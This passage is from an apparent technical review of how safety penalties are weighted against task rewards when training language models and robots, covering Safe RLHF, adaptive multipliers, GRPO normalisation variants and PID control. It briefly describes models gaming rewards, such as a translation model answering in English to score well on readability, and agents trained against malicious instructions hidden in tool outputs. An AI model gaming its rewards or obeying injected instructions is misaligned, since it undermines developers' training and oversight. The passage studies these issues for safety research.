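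The KL penalty may also have distorted the results for the largest weights. The adaptive method divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so the KL penalty keeps its relative strength as λ grows. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary formula, the KL penalty at a weight of 100 was about 50 times weaker, relative to the other terms, than in an adaptive run at the same λ. At a weight of 1 the two formulas are the same, so the KL penalty cannot explain why that weight lost.

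The experiment gives no evidence that any of the weights became too small during training, because it compares only finished models. A weight of 0.01 was probably too small from the first step.

### A fixed penalty that did better

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reached the opposite result. They replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit, much like the one that Zhang and colleagues used for robots,

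J_R(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

They also trained a new cost model on safety labels alone, without comparisons. They then trained a language model with each combination of the two changes to separate their effects, and human evaluators judged the models' answers.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, on the excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
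| New | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, on the excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty won with either cost model, but its effective weight varies. The weight is λ while the average cost exceeds the limit and zero otherwise, so the penalty works like an adaptive multiplier with only two settings. The ordinary fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested still apply when the average cost is within the limit.

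Scale may partly explain the large difference between the last two rows. The new cost model gives a probability between 0 and 1, whereas Safe RLHF's scores can differ from the limit by several points. A multiplier that rises in proportion to the excess over the limit would therefore rise more slowly with the new model, unless the researchers increased its step size. Pandit and colleagues otherwise kept Safe RLHF's main training set-up.

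They prove that if every reward lies between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. With R_max = 5 and ε = 0.05, this guarantee requires a λ of at least 100. If a retrained reward model doubles the range of scores, it requires at least 200. The proof assumes that the best safe policy earns an average reward of at least zero. Without this assumption, the same argument requires λ to be twice as large.

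Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trying several values, and acknowledge that the right one depends on the task. When they set λ to 30, all the answers they tested were safe, but many became much less helpful. In theory, a large λ should not have this effect with this kind of penalty. One possible reason is that whenever a batch of answers exceeds the limit, a weight of 30 changes the model so much that its answers end up well within the limit.

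Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model is only partly convincing. They argue that comparisons can push a harmless answer's score above zero if annotators consistently rank it as more harmful than another harmless answer. In their example, K answers have K labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons outweigh the labels once there are about five answers. But the formula Dai and colleagues published counts both answers' labels again in every comparison. If the safer answer's score is c₂, the other answer's best score c₁ satisfies σ(c₁) = σ(c₂ − c₁), so c₁ = c₂/2, which is negative whenever c₂ is.

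Their measurements are harder to dismiss. They ran Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 test answers from its own data, and it wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe answers. Its overall accuracy was 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84% and 96% for their cost models. A different version or threshold might explain the discrepancy. If the error rate is right, a limit of zero would penalise many harmless answers, whether the weight is fixed or adaptive.

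### How researchers choose the weight

Other recent papers also choose the weight by trial and error. *BSO* (2026) varied a fixed safety penalty while training a half-billion-parameter model. Small penalties barely improved harmlessness, a penalty of 30 worked best, and harmlessness fell at 40 and above. If the penalty works like an ordinary weight on harm, this fall must come from imperfect training or from a test that measures harm differently from training.

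Some methods assume that the developer already knows the right weight. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, criticize an earlier method for this. That method trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its guarantee weakens as the chosen weight gets further from the ideal one, and that distance can be arbitrarily large. Du and colleagues instead update the weight during training.

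Several successors to Safe RLHF have changed the constraint rather than the weight. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD's constraint addresses the problem of very safe answers offsetting a few harmful ones.

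### When an adaptive weight does not settle

A high adaptive multiplier makes the model safer, and the added safety causes the multiplier to fall, allowing harm to return. A fixed weight avoids this problem. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that the usual guarantees apply to an average over the whole run, while developers deploy only the final model.

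They illustrate the problem with a simple mathematical game. In its smallest version, one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it, so the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, x becomes x + αy and y becomes y − αx. The new squared distance from the solution is

(x + αy)² + (y − αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²),

so every step takes the players further away. With α = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the pair spirals outwards.

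The optimistic method reduces such swings by estimating the next gradient. It updates the multiplier using twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. For example, if the gradient has fallen from 3 to 2, the ordinary rule uses 2, but the optimistic rule uses 1, the value the gradient would reach next if it kept falling at the same pace. So the multiplier starts to change more slowly before the cost reaches the limit.

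Li and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, the final policy and multiplier approach the solution at a steady rate. With a neural network, they come within a distance of the solution that depends on training errors. The proof assumes that scores are bounded and that at least one policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

The researchers then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models released by Dai and colleagues. The optimistic method ended with higher reward and better safety scores than the ordinary adaptive method. But the researchers chose settings to make the ordinary method unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the language model's learning rate was about five times as high. The result shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps, but it doesn't show that Safe RLHF was unstable at its original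 settings. Li and colleagues did not test a fixed weight.

### Does a rising task reward erode safety?

A fixed weight risks becoming too small only if getting better at the task also makes harmful behaviour earn more reward. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that it often does not. They studied language models trained on mathematics or programming with verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The training included no harmlessness term. On five sets of harmful instructions, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points from before training to after. In models trained to imitate written solutions, it rose by 24.8 points.

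Their explanation builds on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by w = exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success. If s is its chance of being safe, the average safety changes by

Cov(s, w)/E[w],

with the covariance and the mean taken over the original model's answers. Suppose that a model uses two approaches equally often, and that w is 3 for the more successful one and 1 for the other. If both are safe 90% of the time, training changes nothing. If the successful one is safe 80% of the time and the other always, average safety falls from 90% to 85%.

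The formula describes prompts that appear in training, whereas the safety tests used harmful requests that a mathematics reward never scores. Only experiments can show how mathematics training affects responses to those requests, and the results behind the averages of Cho and colleagues varied across models. A model with 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the 1,000 instructions in the largest test set before training and 15.7% afterwards. Some of the largest falls in harmful answers came from a mathematics model that started at 62.6%. The comparison with imitation is also uneven, because the imitating models improved far more at mathematics. They solved 53% and 60% of the problems in a competition test, up from 13% for their starting model, while the 32-billion-parameter model trained with verifiable rewards reached only 17%.

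Training on a learned helpfulness score can also improve safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained on helpfulness alone won 60.7% of harmlessness comparisons against the model it started from. Safe RLHF won 76.5%, so the harmlessness term still helped. Safe RLHF also earned a higher helpfulness reward, 4.05 against 2.78. A constraint cannot raise the highest attainable reward, so the helpfulness-only run was probably far from its best policy. Further training might have made it more or less safe.

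Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found a case in *SafeSearch* where a verifiable reward did increase harm. They trained language models to look up information and answer factual questions, with a reward of 1 for exactly matching the known answer. They then added safety training and tested the models on three collections of harmful prompts. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO or GRPO. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

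| Agent | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| PPO, task reward only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| PPO with safety reward | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |
| GRPO, task reward only | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| GRPO with safety reward | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 53.7% |

With PPO, training on the task alone made the agent more harmful on all three collections. The agent also searched more often, including with unsafe queries, which tended to accompany harmful answers. With GRPO, however, the agent became less harmful while its accuracy rose by almost the same amount. The training method can therefore matter as much as the task reward.

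SafeSearch gives a harmful answer little chance of earning more reward than a safe one. Every training prompt is either a factual question, which earns only the task reward, or a potentially harmful request, which earns only the safety reward. For harmful requests, an unsafe answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is. An extra term, with a weight of 0.01, rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones. This term is too small to raise an unsafe answer's reward above a safe one's, and because the scores are bounded, further training cannot close the gap. The judge can still make mistakes, and a model could learn to exploit them.

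Zhan and colleagues multiplied the whole safety reward by 0.5 for PPO and 0.1 for GRPO. They tested several weights for the query term and found that the choice had little effect on the results, but they lacked the resources to test other settings. The weight of 0.5 worked less well for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildTeaming prompts.

The weight of 0.1 should have had almost no effect, because it cancels when standard GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. The balance between safety and task performance would then have depended mainly on the mixture of training prompts, about 13% of which were potentially harmful requests.

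## Combining several rewards whose scales differ or change

Developers often train a language model on several rewards together, such as rewards for correct answers, short answers and resistance to attacks. Each reward has its own scale, as the helpfulness and harm scores in Safe RLHF do, and the scales can change at different speeds during training. Weights that balance the rewards at the start may not balance them later. Several recent methods rescale the rewards automatically, which can keep a safety term from losing influence as the task reward grows. But some of these methods magnify the penalties for trivial violations or weaken the safety term once the model is mostly safe.

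### Rewards that stop tracking quality

In an early experiment on this problem, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, 2024). One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the generated line matched the wording of the real one. The other was 1 if a classifier found that the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

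The researchers judged the results by averaging several automatic measures of word overlap and variety. They chose measures that would fall if training pushed either reward too far, so the experiment shows how overoptimisation unfolds but not how common it is. It also provides no direct evidence about human ratings.

Training on one reward at a time raised the evaluation score at first and then lowered it. The reward value at which the score peaks is called the proxy point. A surface fitted to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards peaked at different reward values from the two separate proxy points. Because the rewards are correlated, training on one also changes the other, and a safe stopping value for one depends on the level of the other. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than thresholds from the separate runs.

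The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, and compared five methods.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Uses fixed weights to penalise each reward's squared distance from its threshold |
| μ-PPO | Stays close to the original model while each reward reaches at least its threshold |
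| ξ-PPO | Stays close to the original model while each reward equals its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximises the weighted sum while each reward stays below its threshold |

μ-PPO, ξ-PPO and All-PPO adjust their reward weights during training. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The comparison was reasonably fair to the fixed-weight methods, PPO and PPO-SAT, because each had ten tuning runs, the same number the researchers used to find the thresholds.

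ξ-PPO can give a reward a negative weight, so training pushes the reward back down if it overshoots. A fixed positive weight always pushes it up. The thresholds still had to be right, since moving them by 10% in either direction lowered the final evaluation score.

Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the best fixed weighting depends on how long training lasts. They had tuned PPO and ξ-PPO for 128,000-step runs, and when they trained both for three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better. However, this comparison used only three runs per method and measured text quality, so it does not show that a safety penalty became too small.

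### How group-relative training adds up rewards

Many recent experiments with several rewards use GRPO, which handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16.
2. The program scores each answer on every reward, multiplies the scores by their weights and adds them up.
3. It subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
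4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

If R_j is the total for answer j, its advantage is

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R).

The advantages in a group have a standard deviation of 1 whatever the size of the rewards (unless all the totals are equal). If one reward grows, the updates therefore stay about the same size, but that reward accounts for more of them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how much. When the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

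σ_i / √(σ₁² + … + σ_n²),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i after weighting.

Suppose the weighted safety term has a standard deviation of 1. If the task reward also has a standard deviation of 1, the safety term's correlation with the advantage is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the task reward's standard deviation grows to 10, the correlation falls to 1/√101, or 0.10. The safety term's share of the variance in the advantage is the square of this correlation, so it falls from a half to about 1%.

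The table shows the effect on a group of four answers. The safety term is 1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. Early in training, the task reward is 1 for a good answer and −1 for a poor one. Later, it is 10 or −10.

| Answer | Advantage early in training | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| Good and safe | 1.41 | 1.09 |
| Good but unsafe | 0 | 0.90 |
| Poor but safe | 0 | −0.90 |
| Poor and unsafe | −1.41 | −1.09 |

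Early on, training neither encourages nor discourages the good but unsafe answer. Later, it encourages that answer almost as strongly as the good and safe one. The overall spread of the advantages is the same in both columns, so detecting the change requires measuring the spread of each weighted reward separately.

Leaving out the division in step 3 does not help, because it changes the size of all four advantages but not their proportions. It can even make a model learn a small reward less well. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model used the correct format in 76% of its answers when trained with the division, and in none when trained without it. This is probably because the division enlarges differences in the format reward when all the answers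 in a group are equally correct.

### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO both normalise each reward separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding the results. GDPO also multiplies each normalised reward by its weight before adding, then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

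In the example above, the four answers then score 2, 0, 0 and −2 before any rescaling, both early and late in training. The safety term's correlation with the total stays at 0.71. In general, multiplying a reward by any positive number has no effect.

This changes what the penalty weight has to overcome. Suppose that an answer is either safe or unsafe, and that unsafe answers in a group earn Δ more task reward on average than safe ones. If the program adds the rewards first, safe answers come out ahead on average only if λ is larger than Δ, which is the exchange rate within the group. If it normalises them first, with a weight of w for safety and 1 for the task, safe answers come out ahead by an average of

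(w + ρ)/σ,

where ρ is the correlation between task reward and safety in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the safety score. A correlation is never below −1, so any w above 1 is enough, however profitable unsafe answers become. With several other rewards, w has to exceed the sum of their weights.

This guarantee applies only to averages within a group, so an individual unsafe answer can still have a positive advantage if it does the task well enough. It also requires the group to contain both safe and unsafe answers.

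Separate normalisation also distinguishes between answers whose rewards have the same sum. For example, an answer might earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being safe. In a group of eight answers to the same question, suppose three are correct and safe, one is correct but unsafe, and four are wrong but safe. The unsafe answer and the four wrong ones each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. With separate normalisation, the unsafe answer scores −1.54 and the wrong ones score −0.58, because being unsafe is rarer in this group than being wrong.

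The clearest benefits come from tasks where one reward varies much more than another. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, with rewards for accuracy and readability, and found that GRPO favoured readability, which varied more. One model learnt to answer in English, which scored well on readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. A separate language model judged this model's translations better than the untrained model's in only 36% of comparisons, compared with 69% for MO-GRPO.

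In a similar test with Chinese, 15% of outputs were not in Chinese before training, compared with 69% after GRPO and 6% after MO-GRPO. Correcting the reward by adding a large penalty for answering in the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, which removed most of the difference between the methods.

Liu and colleagues report smaller but fairly consistent gains for GDPO over GRPO. In the tool-use experiment, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% and 76.3%, respectively. They also trained a model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. On a competition test, it solved 29.4% of the problems when trained with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit 6.5% of the time with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO.

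Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Averaged over 15 tests, GDPO did slightly worse than GRPO on two models and slightly better on the third. All the rewards ranged from 0 to 1, so GDPO may have had less mismatch in scale to correct.

A weight can also have less effect than its size suggests. In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, but the share of answers over the limit hardly changed. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that keeping answers short was much easier to learn than solving the problems, so the model learnt it first at almost any weight. If a task is much easier to learn than its safety rule, doubling the safety weight may likewise have little effect.

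When two rewards conflict strongly, weighting them equally can almost stop learning. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favoured long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. Both scores barely changed after training with MO-GRPO. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter equally, but they acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when one reward has priority, and give safety and style as an example.

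### Correcting the scale in other ways

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simple sum of the rewards but divides it by a different number. The variance of the summed reward equals the sum of all the covariances between the individual rewards, including each reward's covariance with itself, so a reward with a large scale dominates the variance. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which does not depend on scale, and divides by the square root of the new total.

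CorrGRPO does not restore a safety term that has become too small. Hu and colleagues show that within a group, every CorrGRPO advantage equals the GRPO advantage multiplied by the same positive number. In the four-answer example, that number is about 7 once the task reward has grown. The advantage of the good but unsafe answer rises from 0.90 to 6.36, and the safety term's correlation with the advantage stays at 0.10. A group in which only safety varies gets no such increase, so groups with large differences in task reward also gain influence relative to it.

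CorrGRPO nevertheless did well in an experiment with a safety reward. The researchers trained tool-using agents to complete a task and ignore malicious instructions hidden in the tools' outputs, earning a reward of 1 for each. On a test not used in training, attacks against a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 6.2% of the time after CorrGRPO and 13.5% after GRPO, and the two other models showed similar improvements. In the training environment, though, attacks succeeded more often after CorrGRPO than after GRPO for two of the three models, at rates of up to 1.5%. Both rewards were always 0 or 1, so the experiment did not test what happens when the task reward outgrows the safety reward.

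Another approach is to measure the scales once, before training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quark Medical Alignment* for a model that answers medical questions, and call the method reference-frozen normalisation. They generate many answers with the starting model and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each reward. Throughout training, they replace each reward r with (r − μ)/σ, limited to a range such as −5 to 5. They prefer fixed values of μ and σ because updating them during training can make its early stages unstable.

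Frozen figures correct a difference in scale that exists at the start, but not one that develops later. In the four-answer example, the task reward has a standard deviation of 1 when training begins, so freezing changes nothing, and a later reward of 10 still counts as 10. The limit of 5 helps somewhat, raising the safety term's correlation with the advantage from 0.10 to 0.20. Frozen figures keep the units the same, so a developer can measure the exchange rate at different times and compare it with the penalty weight.

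The one direct comparison of fixed and continually updated reward statistics found little difference. Ichihara and colleagues fixed the mean and standard deviation of their translation rewards using data from 2021. The model learnt without exploiting either reward, and MO-GRPO, which recalculates the scale for every group, did only slightly better. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than updating it for each group.

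### Hard cases for normalisation

If every answer in a group is equally unsafe, the safety reward cancels out, and training reinforces whichever unsafe answer does the task best. All the versions of GRPO described here share this weakness.

The problem is worst when the model is most unsafe. If each answer has a 90% chance of being unsafe, 43% of groups of eight contain no safe answer. If the chance is 99%, 92% of groups contain none. Larger groups help, but at 99%, about half of groups of 64 would still contain no safe answer. A developer may therefore need to teach the model to give some safe answers before this kind of training can reinforce them.

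The opposite problem arises when nearly all the answers are good. Leng and colleagues consider a group of eight correct answers in which one has a slightly lower secondary reward, such as a reward for brevity. After separate normalisation, that answer's normalised score is −2.47, whether the difference is 0.01 or 0.5. In a group where half the answers are wrong and earn nothing for brevity, each wrong answer's score is only −1.87. Separate normalisation can therefore penalise a correct answer for a trivial difference more heavily than it penalises a wrong answer in another group.

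The researchers' own method, CONCUR, removes such differences when all the answers have a perfect main score. It also prevents a secondary reward from favouring an answer with a lower main score. CONCUR scored at least 6 points higher than GDPO in mathematics on all three models, which they attribute to the rule about perfect scores.

Magnifying rare differences in a safety reward ensures that one dangerous answer among seven safe ones receives a strong penalty, but it gives the same penalty to an answer that the safety classifier scored 0.01 lower than the others by chance. A developer can avoid this by scoring every answer as either acceptable or unacceptable, which removes small differences among acceptable answers. But an insult and instructions for a weapon then count equally, unless the developer gives them separate rewards and weights.

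Normalizing with a frozen mean and standard deviation avoids magnifying trivial differences as long as the safety scores varied widely before training. If violations were rare, it can make the penalty for each one extreme. Suppose the starting model breaks a rule in one answer in 1,000, and the safety reward is 1 for keeping the rule and 0 for breaking it. The standard deviation is about 0.03, so a violation gets a normalized score of about −32. The limit of 5 prevents extreme updates, but it changes this score to −5, which discards most of the penalty. The limit also applies to any other violation rarer than about one in 26 answers.

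A fixed mean and standard deviation can also go out of date, because they may no longer fit the rewards if training moves on to prompts that the starting sample did not cover. Ichihara and colleagues report that the statistics of their translation rewards differed between subject areas in newer data, which made learning with fixed values unstable. Measuring the mean and standard deviation again would correct this, but it would also change what each penalty weight means.

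### Should a mastered safety objective count for less?

Some methods deliberately reduce the weight of a reward once the model does well on it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, normalise each reward separately and then multiply it by

w(1 − s)^γ,

where w is the ordinary weight and s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range. The exponent γ controls how quickly the weight falls. At γ = 0 the method is the same as GDPO, and with a positive γ the weight approaches zero as the average approaches its maximum. The purpose is to concentrate training on whatever the model still does badly.

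In mathematics, the model was more accurate than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It exceeded its length limit more often in 10 of them, but never in more than 1.7% of answers. In programming, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile also rose on three. Performance on the easier objectives thus tended to get slightly worse as performance on the harder ones improved. That may be a good trade for length or formatting, but the researchers did not test a safety reward.

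This treatment would suit a safety reward less well. In the earlier group of eight, one of the four correct answers is unsafe. If 99% of answers across the whole batch are safe and 50% are correct, then with γ at 0.75, a value that Wang and colleagues used, the safety weight falls to 0.03 and the task weight to 0.59. The unsafe answer's score rises from −1.54 to 0.48, so training now makes that answer more likely. The correct and safe answers score only slightly higher, at 0.57.

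Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which such a reversal occurs. For this group, it is log(2.47/0.94) / log(0.50/0.01), or about 0.25. Here 2.47 and 0.94 are the sizes of the answer's normalised safety and task scores, and 0.50 and 0.01 are the shares of answers that are still wrong and still unsafe. As the model gets closer to perfect safety, a smaller γ is enough to reverse the penalty.

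The weight recovers if the model becomes less safe, but not immediately. With the other figures unchanged, the share of safe answers would have to fall to about 86% before training discouraged the unsafe answer again. The formula therefore allows some rate of violations, which depends on γ and on task progress. A developer who set γ to speed up learning probably did not choose that rate deliberately.

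Missed violations add to the risk. If a classifier overlooks half of them, the average safety score looks closer to perfect and the weight on safety falls further. Wang and colleagues state that their method does not require the model to preserve what it has already learnt, and show mathematically that an update can worsen a mastered objective when the objectives conflict.

Xu and colleagues observed a cycle of this kind with formatting. They first tried adjusting the weights so that every reward contributed equally to the total. When formatting scores rose quickly, their program cut the formatting weight and raised the weight on harder skills. Formatting then got worse, the program raised its weight again, and the scores swung back and forth. Such swings in formatting mainly waste training time, but with a safety reward, the model would give more harmful answers each time the score fell.

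Their replacement multiplies a base weight by exp(α max(0, T − s)), where T is a target score, s is the current score and α sets the strength of the effect. This factor is larger than 1 while the score is below the target and falls to 1 when the score reaches it, so an objective's weight never drops below its base value. The formula of Wang and colleagues could have a similar minimum. In the example, a safety weight that never fell below 0.23 would keep the unsafe answer's score negative.

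Xu and colleagues add another factor for medical safety, because a good average can hide rare but fatal errors. This factor raises a reward's weight when the average confidence that the answers are acceptable falls below 0.5. But it also depends on an average, so if 99% of answers are safe and 1% are dangerous, the average is far above 0.5 and the weight does not rise. To respond to rare errors, the program would have to count them separately and compare the count with a limit.

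## Adjusting the weight automatically during training

With an adaptive multiplier, the designer doesn't need to know in advance how heavily to weigh safety against task reward. If a growing task reward strengthens the incentive for unsafe behaviour, measured harm rises and the weight increases in response. However, the weight increases only after violations have occurred, and it depends on measured harm, which may differ from the real harm.

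### The basic update

The usual rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size that the designer chooses. The policy then trains on the penalised objective with the new λ until the next update.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, gives an example with a step size of 0.035, a cost limit of 25 and a measured cost of 50. Under the rule above, each update raises λ by 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875. Suppose the task needs a weight of 10, λ starts at 1, and the cost stays at 50 until the weight is large enough. λ then takes 11 updates to reach 10, and the policy exceeds the cost limit throughout.

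SafePO's own code would take much longer, because it updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. When the violation is constant, Adam moves λ by about 0.035 per update, however large the violation is. Raising λ from 1 to 10 therefore takes about 257 updates, which is more than 5 million training steps at one update per 20,000 steps.

Under the plain rule, λ can rise only as violations accumulate. As long as λ stays above zero, its total change equals η times the sum of the excesses over the limit, counting a cost below the limit as negative. In the earlier example of a return curve, tripling the task reward raised the required weight from 2 to 6. With a step size of 0.035, λ can rise that much only after the excesses add up to 4/0.035, or about 114, for example by exceeding the limit by 10 for about 11 updates.

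If the required weight keeps growing by v per update, the weight λ keeps pace only while the cost stays v/η above the limit. When the required weight grows from 2 to 4 over 100 updates, the cost stays about 0.6 above the limit. When it grows from 20 to 40 in the same time, the excess is 5.7, although the relative growth is the same. A larger step size η would reduce the excess but has drawbacks.

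### Why the cost oscillates

Adaptive multipliers can oscillate with robots, as they can with language models, because the weight λ responds late. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so by the time the cost is back at the limit, λ is larger than the task needs. The cost then falls well below the limit, λ drops too low, and the cycle repeats.

A simplified model shows what determines the size of these swings. Suppose that the cost falls at a rate a(λ − λ*), where λ* is the required weight and a measures how quickly the policy responds. Treating training as continuous, λ changes at the rate η(C − d), where C is the cost. Combining the two gives

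C″ = −aη(C − d),

the equation of a spring without friction. The cost swings around the limit for ever, with a period of 2π/√(aη). If λ* suddenly rises by m, for example because the agent discovers a profitable shortcut, the cost swings up to m√(a/η) above the limit. Quadrupling the step size halves both the period and the height of the swings.

Stooke and colleagues found much the same in 2020 with simulated robots. In most Safety Gym tasks, the basic rule made the cost oscillate or overshoot the limit and settle slowly. In one task, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, λ lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the model. Larger step sizes made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. But returns also fell, because λ jumped between extremes and often left the robot little incentive to learn the task.

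### PID control

Engineers have long faced the same problem with thermostats and other controllers. Stooke and colleagues pointed out that the basic rule is what they call integral control, since it reacts only to the accumulated error. They added the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. At each update, the program computes

Δ = J_C − d,
I ← max(0, I + Δ),
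D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C),
λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the current violation and becomes zero as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The integral term, K_I I, is the basic rule with K_I as its step size. The derivative term, K_D D, responds to a rising cost, even when the cost is within the limit. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows an improvement.

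For example, suppose the limit is 25, K_P and K_D are 0.1, and K_I is 0.01. The cost has just risen from 40 to 50, which brings I to 200. Then λ is 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 5.5. If the cost returns to 25 at the next update, λ drops to 2. The integral term alone would give λ = 2 both times.

In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction, so the swings die out:

C″ + aK_P C′ + aK_I(C − d) = 0.

A controller without the integral term would not work, because the weight would be positive only during a violation. With K_P at 0.1 and a required weight of 2, the cost would settle 20 above the limit. The extra terms also don't remove the lag when λ* grows at a steady rate v, because the cost still has to stay v/K_I above the limit for λ to keep pace.

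In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control damped most of the oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of step sizes. It reduced the total violation during training in all four tasks where they measured it, except at the largest step sizes, where the integral term dominated. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in the button task and made the cost approach the limit more slowly, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

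A quadratic penalty has a similar effect. If the program also subtracts (σ/2) max(0, J_C − d)² from the objective, the effective weight on the cost becomes λ + σ max(0, J_C − d), and the second part acts like a proportional term. *PPO-EAL* (2026) combines a multiplier with a quadratic term and applies the resulting policy to gear assembly on a real robot.

### Keeping the scale of the weight constant

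Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do to keep large weights from destabilising the network, turns the two weights into shares. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the update follows

(1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C,

where ∇ denotes a gradient. At λ = 1 each term gets half the weight, and at λ = 9 the task gets 10% and the cost 90%. The direction of the update is the same as before, and only its length changes.

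The best learning rate for the policy depends on the penalty weight λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car with λ fixed at 1 and at 5. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better when λ was 1, and 0.0003 worked better when it was 5. Their method therefore lowers the learning rate as λ rises. In four simulated tasks, it did as well as or better than constant learning rates, and training was more stable.

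Neither change helps if the task reward grows in scale. When all rewards grow by a factor ρ, the required weight grows by ρ too, so the controller's settings would also have to grow by ρ for training to go as before. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio

s = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

where ‖ ‖ denotes the size of a gradient. The update becomes (1 − u)∇J_R − us∇J_C. At λ = 1, task and cost now have equal influence on the network, whatever their units. If all rewards triple, s triples, and the effective penalty weight, λs, triples with it. λ itself can stay where it is, and no violations are necessary.

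They tested this on a simple robot that moves to a series of goals, multiplying its rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in separate runs. Without the ratio, the three runs differed greatly, and with the largest rewards λ had not reached its final value when training ended. With the ratio, the learning curves were nearly identical. The factor stayed the same throughout each run, so the test did not cover the shifts within a run that they also warn about.

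The program measures the ratio at every update, so the ratio should adapt to such a change, but the penalty rises whether the extra reward comes from unsafe or safe behaviour. If a car discovers a faster safe route, the reward gradient grows and the penalty grows with it, which may make the car needlessly cautious.

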